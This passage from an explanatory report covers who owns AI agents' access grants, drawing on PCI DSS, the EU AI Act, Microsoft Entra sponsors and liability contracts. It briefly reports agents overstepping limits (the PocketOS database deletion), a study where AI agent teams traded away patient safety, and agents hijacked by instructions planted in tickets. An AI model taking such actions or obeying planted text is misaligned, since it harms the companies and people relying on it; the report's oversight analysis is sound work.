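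Version 4.0.1 of the standard limits application and system accounts to the least privilege necessary, a rule that became mandatory after 31 March 2025 (WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges*). The company must also review these accounts' access periodically, correct anything inappropriate and have management acknowledge that the access is still appropriate, according to WithPCI's copy of requirement 7.2.5.1. The company sets the interval for these reviews through its own risk analysis, but it must review people's accounts at least every six months. A different manager could give the acknowledgment each time, so a company can comply without anyone owning the grant from one review to the next.

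The EU AI Act comes closer to naming a person. Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

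The billing agent's work probably isn't high-risk under the Act, though an agent that screened job applicants would be. Even for that agent, Article 26 concerns people who oversee a system in use. An overseer might notice that the agent is rejecting good candidates but have no say in which personnel records it can read.

### Owners and sponsors in Entra

Microsoft's product separates technical control from accountability. An owner in Entra is usually a developer or administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials, so Lang would be an owner. The sponsor is closer to a grant owner. Sponsors decide whether the company still needs the agent and can request access for it. They can also disable it, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is sensible because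 it makes stopping an agent easier than restarting it.

The sponsor can be a group instead of a person. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) says the sponsor should quickly answer the question "who is responsible for this agent?" Yet an agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, so an administrator who asks who is responsible may get the name of a department. An owner can also be another program, so a company should check that no agent can manage its own identity.

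Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Microsoft describes the transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager as automatic, but also lists it as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for departing staff. Microsoft says the task can't run unless the sponsor has a manager on record. Perhaps Entra has both a built-in transfer and one that administrators can schedule. A company can find out by creating a test employee who sponsors a test agent and then removing the employee.

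Even when the transfer works, the new sponsor may not know about it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without notification workflows, the agent passes silently to the manager and keeps all its permissions. Newer policies, still in preview, can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically. Another preview policy notifies owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. These policies would catch an abandoned agent, but not an active one whose sponsor never checks it.

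Entra also attaches a sponsor to an agent's identity rather than to each permission. That works for the directory account because it has one purpose, and Teller could sponsor it. The agent's PostgreSQL login and its account at the regulator's site are outside the directory, so the company still needs the register to record Hallam and Brandt.

### Does one name work better than several?

The closest recent experiment used AI agents in place of people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Anthropic model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.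 No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The researchers then had the project manager make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. They repeated this with a second task, a news recommender whose safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the lead added to the ordinary team's safety score.

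| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +79 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +23 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +38 | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −1 | −6 |
| All five together | +26 | +1.5 |

The combined result for the recommender wasn't statistically significant. Results were more consistent when the project manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The lead and the document together added 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the recommender.

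In some teams, the researchers told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Neither this nor requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. Responsibility seems to have helped most when one agent had it along with the power to make repairs.

Records of the sepsis runs suggest this was because ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these behaviors accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. The researchers caution that this share isn't a causal estimate, because they observed the behaviors and didn't assign them. The same behaviors explained much less on the recommender.

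This is only indirect evidence about human owners. The safety lead worked on the program throughout the task and could edit it directly, while Hallam runs a finance department and may look at the refund grant once a quarter. The study didn't vary anyone's permissions. Its safety score also rises when a team accepts higher costs, so part of the lead's effect may have come from favoring safety over cost. A human owner with a budget to meet could favor lower costs instead.

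In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what they believed was another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. An emergency is very different from a calendar reminder about database permissions, so this evidence is indirect. It still supports putting one name in the owner field, especially since doing so takes almost no effort.

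### Can the owner become a scapegoat?

Naming someone in a register also makes them easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a nearby human who had little control over it. That person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

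One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Brandt could be in a similar position if the register listed a filing limit that no system enforced.

In a more recent case, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators faulted both the safety driver's inattention and the company's poor safety practices. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. When Amazon attributed its Kiro outage to "user error", it likewise directed attention to an engineer, although someone else may have set up the role the engineer used.

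The objection is strong against a company that only adds names to a register. It is weaker if the owner can refuse the grant, can see what the agent does with it, and can stop the agent without anyone's permission. The owner also needs few enough grants to have time to review each one.

The owner's responsibility should match those powers. Hallam can fairly answer for letting the agent issue refunds of up to $1,000 and for ignoring a failed test of that limit, but not for a model fault nobody had told her about or for an engineer who raised the limit to $10,000 overnight. Brandt's acceptance mentions the untested site for the same reason. If the site later accepts two reports in one month, the record will show that the company knew of the gap and that Brandt chose to go ahead, and he can be asked to explain that decision.

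A company can look for signs that the people who own access decisions have real control. If none of them has narrowed, refused or revoked a grant in a year, they are probably approving whatever they receive, though every grant may have been right. The company can also look at what happened to an owner who suspended an agent that turned out to be working properly. If that owner got into trouble, the others will have learned not to suspend agents.

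Even these conditions won't stop a company from blaming an owner after a public failure. But the owner will have a record of what they knew, what they asked for and who turned it down, which they can use in their own defence.

### Customer, vendor and infrastructure provider

Three or more firms may have contributed to one bad action. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder and Railway disagreed over how to divide the fault between the customer and the platform. The companies that made the agent and its model also had some influence over what happened.

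People harmed by an agent will usually seek a remedy from the company that deployed it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whose fare claim relied on wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Small decisions like this don't bind other courts, but a customer of the fictional company who received the wrong refund could reasonably expect the same result.

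How the firms then divide the cost depends mainly on their contracts. A sensible starting point is that each firm answers for what it could have prevented:

| Failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent's login can write to 40 tables when it needs four | The customer, which assigned the role |
| An update adds a "delete ticket" action without notice | The agent's vendor |
| Every token the platform offers can delete a database | The infrastructure provider |
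| A ticket contains instructions that hijack the agent | The vendor can make this less likely; the customer can limit the damage |

More than one firm may belong in a row. If a platform sells only all-powerful tokens and says so clearly, a customer that stores one where an agent can read it has also made a mistake. If the platform hides the token's powers in its documentation, most of the fault is the platform's, because the customer couldn't have known what it was granting.

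The law fills few of these gaps for businesses. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under them, and compensation for lost data excludes data used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contract or ordinary national law.

The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model or the tools, to keep logs that the customer can read, and to provide a contact who can halt the agent at any hour. It should also define "incident" carefully. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for firms that train and test agents, and said that the practices might also apply to companies that deploy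 them. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and it counts an attacker's planted text as an instruction. A vendor that promised to report only control incidents so defined might not have to tell the customer that someone had hijacked its agent.

No contract can make the vendor the grant owner, because the vendor doesn't decide what the customer's staff and software may do with the customer's records. The owner has to be someone at the customer who can cut off access through accounts the customer controls. If the billing agent ran on a vendor's service and only the vendor could disable its credentials, Hallam would have to ask the vendor to stop the refunds and wait for a reply. She should refuse the grant until the company can stop the refunds itself.
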